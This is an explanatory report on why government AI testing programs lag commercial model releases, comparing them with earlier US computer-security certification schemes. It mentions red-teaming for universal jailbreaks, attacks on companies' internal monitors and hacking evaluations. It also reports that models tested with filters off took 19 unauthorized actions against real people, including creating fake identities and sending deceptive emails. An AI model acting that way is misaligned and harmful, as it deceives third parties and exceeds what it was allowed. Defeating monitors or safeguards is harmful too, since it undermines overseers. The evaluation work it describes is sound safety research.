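# How government AI testing and AI-building programs can keep pace with commercial AI companies

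## What government AI testing programs do and how far they lag

Government AI testing programs measure what the most advanced AI systems can do, what harm those systems could cause and how well their safeguards hold. Britain opened the first one, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organizations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make most of the systems these programs test, and the fastest companies now release a major new model every two or three months.

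Public bodies move more slowly than AI companies. They request money a year or more ahead, hire through formal competitions and buy equipment under rules meant to prevent favoritism and waste. A government testing program therefore always risks finishing a careful evaluation of a model after its maker has replaced it. The size of that risk depends on how fast the companies and the government each move, and both speeds can be measured at least roughly.

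A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in spring may be well behind it by winter. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and look for security holes in a computer network. Its developers do not know in advance exactly how good it will be at each task, so someone has to test it.

### Evaluating, red-teaming, and building or buying

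Evaluators test a frontier model by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Some tests are lists of questions, with answers marked by software. Others give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by AISI, describes the institute's simple and elaborate tests of hacking. Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained problems, such as taking apart a program to learn how it works or breaking into a website. Its cyber ranges simulate whole company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out an attack. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete.

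A model will score below its real ability if it gets too little time, too few tools or clumsy instructions. Evaluators try to prevent this through elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They also care a great deal about timing. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the model's release, when the developer can still respond to a bad result by tightening safeguards, limiting access or delaying the release.

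Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker or misuser would. AISI's red team looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods of getting past a model's protections, among other things. The UK government acknowledged in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, even as safeguards improved. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By July, its staff were also attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

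Evaluation and red-teaming measure different things, and readers of test results often confuse them. To find the limit of a model's hacking ability, an evaluator switches off the safeguards. The score then measures what the model can do without safeguards, and is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the product. A red team leaves the safeguards on because it is testing them.

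Governments also want AI for their own work, which they either buy from the companies or build. A tester can manage with a few weeks of access to a model, but a department that wants to use one needs a contract, a security approval and staff who know how to use it. A government that wants to train its own model needs a very large amount of compute (the processing power used to train, run or test AI models) and people whom the companies are also trying to hire. The same office can both test AI and use it. In 2026, for example, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform.

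### The main institutions

AISI is a research organization inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute to mark a tighter focus on crime and national security. It has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, but no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount how this weakness showed in the autumn of 2026, when AISI lost its early access to new American models for 17 days after the White House reportedly asked the companies to hold them back.

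Its American counterpart has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission away from safety in the broad sense, toward technical standards and tests for national-security dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a government-wide switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

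CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described a center that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The British and American bodies have worked together. AISI lists joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026.

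The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive American networks, is new to AI testing. Under Executive Order 14409, it decides whether a model's hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold, which makes the model a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it changes as models improve.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is closer to a regulator than a laboratory. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider that refuses. AISI lacks these legal powers.

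### How fast the models change

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, but held back public access for a time. Seventy-five days later, on November 17, it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanies a release (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Anthropic had moved at the same pace the previous winter, releasing Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

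A testing body that covers several companies sees new models more often than that. If three companies each release a model every 75 days, a new one arrives every 25 days on average, and the releases cluster. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared on November 9, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra's. Release dates also don't reflect every change. In the spring, AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already tested, and this version finished a range that no model had finished before.

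Release dates show how often the models change but not by how much. For that, most testers now use task length. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR is a research nonprofit that applies the idea to software work. AISI applies it to hacking, in roughly these steps:

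1. Give every task in the narrow suite a length, by timing human experts (for over a third of the tasks) or by asking experts for an estimate.
2. Run each model on the tasks with a fixed allowance of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.
3. From the success rates, work out the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the answer was 16 minutes.
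4. Fit an exponential curve through the best models of each period and read off how long the horizon takes to double.

The doubling time has shrunk. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put it at eight months in some areas. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In February 2026, AISI re-estimated the doubling time for hacking at 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above even this faster trend, and in May AISI could not yet say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper curve. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, so two organizations using different tasks have arrived at similar figures.

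The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons measured for individual models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through METR's analysis. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could shift a given model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. As an example of how imprecise a single estimate can be, Cotra cites METR's figure for Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

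AISI's suite of narrow tasks is also close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish them. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, AISI could not have calculated a horizon. AISI has since shown that raising such limits also changes how fast the frontier appears to move. METR's researchers were in a similar position by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement was becoming more difficult. A doubling time of 4.7 months is usable for planning, but it predates the strongest models and is more likely to understate the pace of progress than to overstate it, at least for hacking.

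The best recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and models solved it the first time it was used for testing. The institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

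The result is limited because AISI ran the models with their hacking safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also cannot calculate a new doubling time from it, because it cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its predecessors.

Government budgeting, hiring and purchasing take months or years. American agencies begin work on a budget request about 18 months before the fiscal year it covers, and Britain's 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets through to 2029. Filling a US federal job takes around three months, and longer if the post needs a security clearance. A large competitive purchase commonly takes a year or more. The table compares these round figures with a release every two and a half months and with AISI's two doubling times.

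| Government process | Rough length | New models from one company meanwhile | Growth in task length (doubling every 8 months) | Growth in task length (doubling every 4.7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a federal job | 3 months | 1 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Large competitive purchase | 12 months | about 5 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| US budget request, first draft to start of fiscal year | 18 months | about 7 | 4.8 times | 14 times |

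### Lag as a sum of delays

Suppose a government notices that it needs a new test, say for a kind of attack that models have only just begun to manage. The time until anyone can read a result is a sum:

total lag = notice + fund + hire + build + obtain access + run + report

Each delay matters because models keep improving during it. If their ability doubles every D months and a test takes B months to prepare, their ability doubles B/D times during preparation. By the time the test is ready, models are 2^(B/D) times as able as those it was designed for.

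Zero Energy needed five months. If D is 8 months, models would be 1.5 times as able by the end of that time. If D is 4.7 months, they would be 2.1 times as able after five months and 5.9 times as able after a year. A designer who wants the test to stay hard after it is finished has to add that time to the development time. For a test that takes five months to build and should last another twelve, the exponent is 17/4.7, so with D at 4.7 months the designer needs to aim at tasks about 12 times as long as today's models can handle.

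"Times as able" here means "able to complete tasks that many times as long", but equal multiples of length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The formula is therefore useful for comparing delays but not for predicting scores.

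A smooth curve in task length hides how suddenly a single test can stop being useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved Zero Energy in none of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled in early September, solved it in every attempt it finished. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of models, since Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, and AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Even so, the success rate on any one test can jump from zero to 100% within a single release, and the test is then of little use for ranking later models.

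Past evaluations show roughly how long several stages of testing take. Running a test is quick. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, though repeated runs, elicitation and analysis add to that. Waiting for access can add days or weeks. AISI's exclusion lasted 17 days, more than a fifth of OpenAI's 75-day release interval. Reporting can also take weeks. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them 47 days later, on November 9, after Anthropic had reviewed the text. In the meantime, METR had published a broader assessment based on much more inside information, so it already considered the summary out of date on the day it appeared.

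Some of these delays can run side by side. A program can negotiate access while it builds the test, and try out the test on older models while it waits for the new one. It can brief ministers or the developer as results come in and leave the polished report for later. Other steps have to queue. Nobody can start work before there is money for a salary, a test needs people to build it, and the run needs both a finished test and a model that exists. Findings come after the run. With access moved alongside the rest, the sum becomes:

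total lag = notice + the longer of (fund + hire + build) and (obtain access) + run + report

With invented but plausible numbers, a program might take 2 months to notice, 12 to fund, 4 to hire, 5 to build, 2 to obtain access, 1 to run and 1 to report. Done strictly in order, these steps take 27 months. Overlapping the access talks with other steps cuts the total to 25. A program with money it can redirect and staff who can start immediately skips funding and hiring, and finishes in 9 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models grow about 40-fold over 25 months and a little under 4-fold over 9.

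Most of the lag in this example comes from funding and hiring, before any testing begins. Faster testing software would save about a month. A standing team with flexible money would save 16 months, and it can also shorten the first term, because people who test models every week tend to notice a new danger earlier than people who read about it. The example favors standing teams by assuming that their staff already have the right skills, whereas a team of hacking specialists could not build a biology test right away.

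### Three meanings of keeping pace

People who say government should keep pace with AI companies may mean any of three things, and the prospects for each are quite different.

Keeping pace can mean matching the companies' capability, which requires a public model as good as theirs. This is very hard. Strong commercial laboratories make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and even these trail the leading closed models. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed on hacking tasks about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. A government that downloaded the best open-weight model would start with that gap, and one that trained its own would have to beat those laboratories to do better.

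Keeping pace can also mean being able to use what the companies make. Benchmark progress probably exaggerates this problem. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about real work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the companies that build the models get that much less out of them on messy everyday work, an agency that adopts a model six months late has lost less than the doubling times imply. This reasoning doesn't extend to hacking, because an attacker can fail repeatedly and still profit from one success, while an office needs a tool that works nearly every time.

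The remaining meaning of keeping pace is understanding the models in time to act, and the deadline depends on the action. To change how a company releases a model, a government needs test results before the release. Thesis9 reports that AISI tested a pre-deployment version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk hacking help, although the sequence alone does not prove that the test caused the change. To warn everyone else, a government has more time, roughly until a model that anyone can download has the same ability.

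Zero Energy is a good argument for the second kind of deadline, because it shows that a program can understand the companies in time even if it fails completely to match them. Its test design was disappointing, since models beat it at the first attempt, and AISI has no frontier model of its own. Yet on the day AISI published, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, put out *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organizations to take whatever they can off the internet, patch the rest within hours, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC expected open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Adding AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months to the date of GPT-6 Astra's unveiling puts that between January and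 April, one to four months after the warning, which was enough notice to be useful but left little time to prepare.

That margin is narrow partly because AI models change so quickly. The Associated Press account compares AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, whose staff crash cars into walls, publish the data and set standards without needing to manufacture cars. But a car design stays on sale for years after its crash test. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

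Test results also have to reach the people who must act on them in time. CAISSI may well understand the latest models, and the White House may be hearing about them, but a hospital or a power company cannot patch its systems based on test results that nobody has published. In August, Congress itself was asking why the center's reports had stopped.

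## Earlier government programs that tested commercial computer products too slowly

The US government began testing commercial computer products in the early 1980s, and its testers have rarely kept up with the companies. Evaluators at the National Security Agency (NSA) rated operating systems against the "Orange Book". Private laboratories later took over that work under an international standard called the Common Criteria. A separate program validates encryption products under a standard called FIPS 140, and FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal use. Officials in all four programs tried to shorten the delays, with mixed results.

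### The Orange Book

In 1981 the Defense Department set up a center inside the NSA to encourage manufacturers to build computers that the military could trust with secrets. In 1983 the center published its criteria in a book with an orange cover, which sorted systems into classes from D (the lowest) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (the highest). A C2 system made each person log in, recorded what they did and let them decide who could read their files. From B1 up, the system also had to enforce classification labels, so that a user with a "secret" clearance could not open a "top secret" file even if its owner wanted to share it.

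Chokhani (1992) describes how a product earned a rating under the center's Trusted Product Evaluation Program:

1. Two or three evaluators visited the company and judged whether the planned design could reach the class it wanted.
2. While the company built the product, three to five evaluators advised on how the criteria applied to it.
3. Once the design stopped changing, a team of five to eight took training in the product's internals, read all its documentation and wrote an assessment for a board of senior experts.
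4. The team then examined and tested the finished product. If it passed, the center added it to a public list.

The National Computer Security Center meant these phases to run alongside development, so that the rating would arrive at about the same time as the product. But in about 1996 it estimated, in *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, that a C2 or B1 evaluation took a year once a product was ready for it. Companies were supposed to have the product ready for evaluation about eight months before release, so a company that followed this advice would still sell its product for about four months without a rating. The center also acknowledged that a product might go through several releases during the evaluation.

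The program also finished very few evaluations. The yearly totals in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) add up to 76 between 1984 and 1998, and until 1994 the evaluators never completed more than six in a year. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led secure-software work at Microsoft, recalls that companies thought they understood the criteria but soon found that the evaluators read them differently. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product. In 1984 it got only a C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files were free of data from deleted ones. Evaluators and companies argued over such questions on an online forum, which collected more than 2,500 entries.

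A rating applied only to one version in one configuration, and buyers often needed something else. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) pointed out that none of the computers the center had rated included network software in the evaluated product, although many of their owners would connect them to networks. Installing that software formally voided the evaluation and added security-relevant code that no evaluator had examined. The center had the same problem, because its evaluators worked on Dockmaster, a computer whose B2-rated operating system was too old to support a website. The center had to host its web pages on another machine.

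The National Computer Security Center's remedy was the Rating Maintenance Phase, or RAMP, which let a product's rating carry over to new versions. An analyst employed by the company studied the security effects of each change as the developers made it. An NSA contact followed the work, and a review board approved or refused the new version's rating. RAMP put the burden of proof on the company, and the center expected it to take far less time than a full evaluation. But a product still needed an initial year-long evaluation, and the center's 1989 *Rating Maintenance Phase Program* limited RAMP to classes up to B1. For B2 and above, the classes that the center most wanted companies to reach, evaluators had to examine the exact version.

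Few companies built high-security products. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had earned a B2 rating or better, and Digital Equipment canceled its high-security system that year for lack of customers. The government turned to a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92", and told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of completed evaluations rose to a peak of 17 in 1994.

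By then the NSA was also looking for private laboratories to take over evaluations in the lower classes. A conference report from IEEE (1996) describes a trial in which a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, evaluated Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix. The contractor had spent about six person-years and had finished only the design stage. A private firm following the same steps was also slow, which suggests that much of the slowness came from the procedure itself.

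### Common Criteria

European governments had already changed the procedure. Under their shared criteria, a company stated which security functions its product had and a commercial laboratory checked them, so the company did not have to add features that a government had chosen in advance. In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, Smith counted evaluations on American, British and Australian lists and found that the number rose from about three a year in the 1980s to 30 a year from 1994, with most of the growth coming from the European scheme. The use of commercial laboratories probably explains much of this growth, but the European scheme was also more flexible and cheaper. Smith cites a European evaluation that cost about $1 million, while a roughly comparable American one had cost $2.5 million.

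The American, Canadian and European governments then merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to run the American side. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how products were tested. A company wrote a description of its product's security functions and hired one of ten accredited laboratories to test them. Government validators checked the laboratory's work at each stage, and the NSA issued a certificate if they were satisfied. From July 2002, when agencies bought products for systems that handled classified or intelligence information, federal policy required them to choose products that had passed this or an equivalent test.

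Companies new to the process were often surprised by how long it took. They spent about six months on average preparing documents before a laboratory could start testing. By February 2006, NIAP had 127 evaluated products on its list and another 142 in evaluation. Five to seven new products entered evaluation each month, but the list had grown by only about two a month since January 2002, so the backlog was bound to grow. In a GAO survey, 18 agencies had bought evaluated products. Ten of them said the list lacked the latest versions, and seven could not find products they needed.

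NIAP had its own version of RAMP, which let a company submit only the changes in a new release. Companies could also start an evaluation before the product went on sale, and one company that GAO visited had done so. GAO recommended training for companies and better records of what the tests achieved. The Defense Department agreed in principle but said that NIAP lacked the resources to expand its training.

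NIAP eventually solved the speed problem mainly by testing less. According to Lipner, independent researchers had by then shown that evaluated products resisted attacks no better than others, and governments came to believe that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit. In 2014 NIAP announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. From then on, it would run only narrow tests of specific functions.

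### FIPS 140

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data inside a phone, router or disk drive. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to a validation program that NIST runs with Canada's cybersecurity agency. Government reviewers read the report, send back comments and eventually issue a certificate. The certificate covers a particular version, so a company that fixes a flaw may have to go back to the program before agencies can treat the corrected version as validated.

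Much of the delay has come before a reviewer opens the report. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from the sec-certs project, which archives NIST's public queue, shows that a security component of Amazon's cloud servers spent at least 377 days in the queue, 329 of them waiting for review to begin. Another sec-certs entry shows that an Intel module spent 250 of its 341 days waiting for review. Two modules are too few to establish an average. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* puts validation time at 18 to 30 months, though Keyfactor sells security software and has a reason to hurry its customers.

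NIST has tried to speed up validation in two main ways. In 2024 it began offering interim validations, for which reviewers relied more on the laboratory's report and issued certificates lasting two years instead of five. It has also automated the testing of encryption algorithms, using a server that sends the product test inputs and checks the outputs. Much of the standard is harder to automate because it concerns the module's design, documentation and physical protection.

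The queue is now shrinking. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules on July 24, and a later sec-certs snapshot shows 201 on September 8. NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows 181 on November 30. Of the 172 that NIST named, only 13 were waiting for a review to start, while 69 were under review and 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments, which suggests that more of the delay now comes during the review. But some products still wait a long time for a review to start, including an SK hynix storage drive that had been waiting since August 2025.

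Companies also had a deadline for moving to the current version of NIST's standard, FIPS 140-3, which dates from 2019. Certificates under the 2001 version, FIPS 140-2, remained active until September 21, 2026, so the changeover took seven years. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* explains that after that date the old certificates go onto a "historical" list. Agencies should not choose those modules for new systems, but they do not automatically have to remove them from existing ones. The deadline made companies move to the new standard, but it also sent makers of products that still worked well back into the validation queue. Companies that need validation for new encryption designed to resist quantum computers have to use the same queue.

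### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the General Services Administration's program for assessing cloud services, dates from 2011. Before then, each agency assessed a cloud service for itself, even if another agency had just done the same work. Under FedRAMP, the cloud company hires an accredited assessor, one agency sponsors the service and accepts the risk, and other agencies can reuse the results. At the middle of FedRAMP's three security levels, the company has to meet 323 requirements and explain in writing how it meets each one. Preparation could cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, and approval often took more than a year. A company also needed a sponsoring agency before it could easily sell to any agency.

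Cloud companies change their software constantly, so a single test soon goes out of date. FedRAMP therefore required monthly vulnerability reports, a yearly reassessment and government approval before any "significant change". The approval requirement could delay a security improvement as easily as a risky change.

FedRAMP 20x, the redesign announced in March 2025, replaces much of the written explanation with evidence that software can collect from the running service. Companies show that they achieve a shorter list of security outcomes, and the program aimed to automate the checks on at least 80% of its requirements. The pilot did not require a sponsoring agency. The program also began letting companies give notice of many changes instead of waiting for approval.

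By the summer of 2025, FedRAMP had approved 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total. The General Services Administration said that final reviews were down to about five weeks. That figure excludes the months a company spends preparing. Nearly all of the approvals went through the old procedure, because the 20x pilot had only just produced its first few. The increase is therefore better evidence that clearing a review backlog speeds up approvals than that automated testing does. In August 2025 the program began prioritizing AI services for everyday government use, and later that year it extended the 20x pilot to the middle security level.

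### Why the same delays kept coming back

The table compares the delays with OpenAI's 75-day release interval.

| Program and stage | Delay | New models from one company meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, C2 or B1 evaluation | about 12 months | about 5 |
| Common Criteria, documents before testing | about 6 months | about 2 |
| FIPS 140, the two modules tracked by sec-certs | 341 and 377 days | 4 to 5 |
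| FIPS 140, Keyfactor's estimate for validation | 18 to 30 months | 7 to 12 |
| FedRAMP before the redesign | often over 12 months | 5 or more |

All four programs tested a fixed version of a product that its maker kept changing. The remedies, RAMP, NIAP's maintenance program and FedRAMP's change notices, all rely on the company to examine its own changes and report the ones that matter. This saves a lot of time when the company can list its changes and work out their consequences, but the government has to trust the company's analysis.

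The programs also had too few qualified people. Smith thinks staff limits explain the small number of Orange Book evaluations, since the NSA's center at first did all of them itself. Private laboratories helped, but the government still had to check their work. NIAP lost about four government validators and six contractors in 2005. Its director told GAO that many validators were close to retirement and that recent graduates did not find the job attractive. New validators needed 12 to 24 months of training. An AI program that relies on private testers could be slowed in the same way if only a few officials can judge the testers' work.

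Paperwork grew because evaluators could not test computer systems exhaustively. The National Research Council explained that the systems were too complex, so evaluators looked for indirect evidence, such as good documentation and careful development practices. The Orange Book required little documentation for its C2 and B1 classes, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even for those, saying they could not understand the products without them. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

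Finally, buyers found ways around the requirement. The policy that made NIAP testing compulsory let agencies defer compliance case by case, including when the evaluated products lacked the latest technology. Testing was so slow that this must have been common. Smith notes that Britain enforced its rule on buying evaluated products, while the United States did not. Agencies also bypassed FedRAMP. When Congress's auditors surveyed 24 large agencies in 2019, 15 said they did not always use it, and one was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through the program.

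Waivers are understandable when the alternative is an outdated product, but they give companies less reason to pay for certification, which keeps the list of tested products short. "C2 by '92" is a partial exception. Lipner thinks it worked because most large companies had their standard operating systems evaluated, which made it hard for an agency to buy one without a rating. The requirement was modest enough for ordinary products to meet.

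### Did slow testing still improve security?

Defenders of these programs have some good evidence that testing made products more secure, even when certificates came late. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that the average evaluation led to two or three fixes. In the early years of FIPS 140, NIST looked at 164 modules in testing and found security flaws in about half of them.

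Testing can also improve products that evaluators never test. Six of the seven companies that GAO visited said that evaluation had a positive influence on how they developed software. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective blog post, traces many of today's federal security requirements back to the Orange Book's C2 class. Those requirements are still in the NIST catalog from which FedRAMP takes its requirements.

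But it is hard to say how much safer the programs made anyone. NIAP had not systematically collected data on the flaws and fixes, partly because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. A company whose product had a flawed feature could also drop that feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. Lipner doubts that the Orange Book deserves all the credit for C2 features, since companies might have added them anyway, and he concludes that its costs probably outweighed its benefits. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the Common Criteria, told GCN (2007) that evaluation had some benefit but was "not cost-effective". I̶n̶ ̶s̶h̶o̶r̶t̶,̶

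 the evidence that testers found real flaws is much stronger than the evidence that agencies ended up with safer systems for the money.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The older programs checked whether a product met a specification. Evaluators knew what a C2 system should do before they saw one, and the company knew what it had to prove. AI evaluators usually try to find out what a model can do, including things its developer did not intend or expect. They can learn a lot just by running it, as AISI did on Zero Energy, without months of paperwork.

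This advantage mostly applies to positive results. One successful attack proves that a model can break into a network, but even many failed attempts may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full abilities. The National Research Council described a similar limit in 1991, writing that testing could add to an evaluator's confidence but could not be the only basis for a rating. An AI program that has to certify that a model is *not* dangerous may therefore ask for the same sort of indirect evidence that slowed Orange Book evaluations.

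Findings about AI abilities also stay useful longer than the old security ratings did. A C2 rating was weak evidence about the next version of an operating system, because a single change could break its security. A finding that a model can hack successfully is still useful after the company replaces the model, since the next one will probably be at least as capable. Test results for safeguards are more like the old ratings, because a company can weaken or strengthen its safeguards with any update.

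RAMP would be difficult to copy for AI. The maker of an operating system could list the changes in its code and explain what each one did, but a developer that trains a model further has no comparable list of what the model has learned. For instance, an analysis of the developer's changes might not have predicted that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview would outperform the one AISI had already tested. Rerunning the important tests on each new version makes more sense, and automated tests can make this fairly cheap.

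AI testing most resembles these earlier programs when a government has to make a pass-or-fail decision. The NSA, which ran the Orange Book program, now decides which models count as covered frontier models. Each decision applies to a particular model, so the agency has to decide again for each new release. If three companies released models as often as OpenAI, the NSA would have to make about 15 decisions a year to avoid a backlog. The Orange Book evaluators completed at most six evaluations a year in their first decade.

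Those evaluators did have more leverage than today's AI testers, because companies that wanted a rating had to show them the product and its internal design, often well before release. AI companies can sell their models without a rating from AISI or CAISI, so they have less reason to cooperate.

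## Getting access to models before release

AI companies have mostly let governments test their models. They get free help from specialists, and some probably hope that cooperating will prevent stricter laws. In 2025, CAISSI, then known as CAISI, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But when access is voluntary, the company decides which models to share, in what form and for how long. The United States added a formal voluntary scheme in 2026, and the European Union now legally requires some access.

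### What a company hands over

At a minimum, a company can give testers access to the interface its customers use a few weeks before release. Testers can then attack the product as the public will get it. They learn less about the limits of the model's abilities, because it refuses many dangerous requests and separate filters block others.

To find those limits, testers need a version without safeguards, which they also have to contain. AISI had this kind of access in July 2026, when it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the institute gave the models internet access and turned off key filters. The models then took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub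 and sending deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviors and started building tighter network controls.

A company can also share the model's internal reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. Customers often see only a summary. The full text can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard, because it misread the instructions or because it treated the task as a possible test.

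The most complete form of access is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. With the weights, a government could run the model on its own machines, retrain it to remove its safeguards and hide the tests from the developer. The company could not switch off access halfway through. But companies have a good reason to refuse, because anyone who copies the weights has the product, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has said the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

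### Voluntary agreements

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements to give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests and left out other frontier companies. Three of those companies, Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to early testing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

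Britain's arrangement also depends on goodwill. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective, and note that its pre-deployment evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, defends the voluntary approach. It endorses a proposal that companies share models with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before release, so the government can spot threats and coordinate a response. The proposal would need no new law. The institute mainly worries that a mandatory checkpoint, however well meant, would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

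The voluntary approach is quick to set up, and three large companies joined in May without waiting for Congress. But the companies whose models most need testing may not be the most willing to share them. A company also has the strongest reason to withhold a model, or hand it over late, when a rival is about to release one.

### Executive Order 14409

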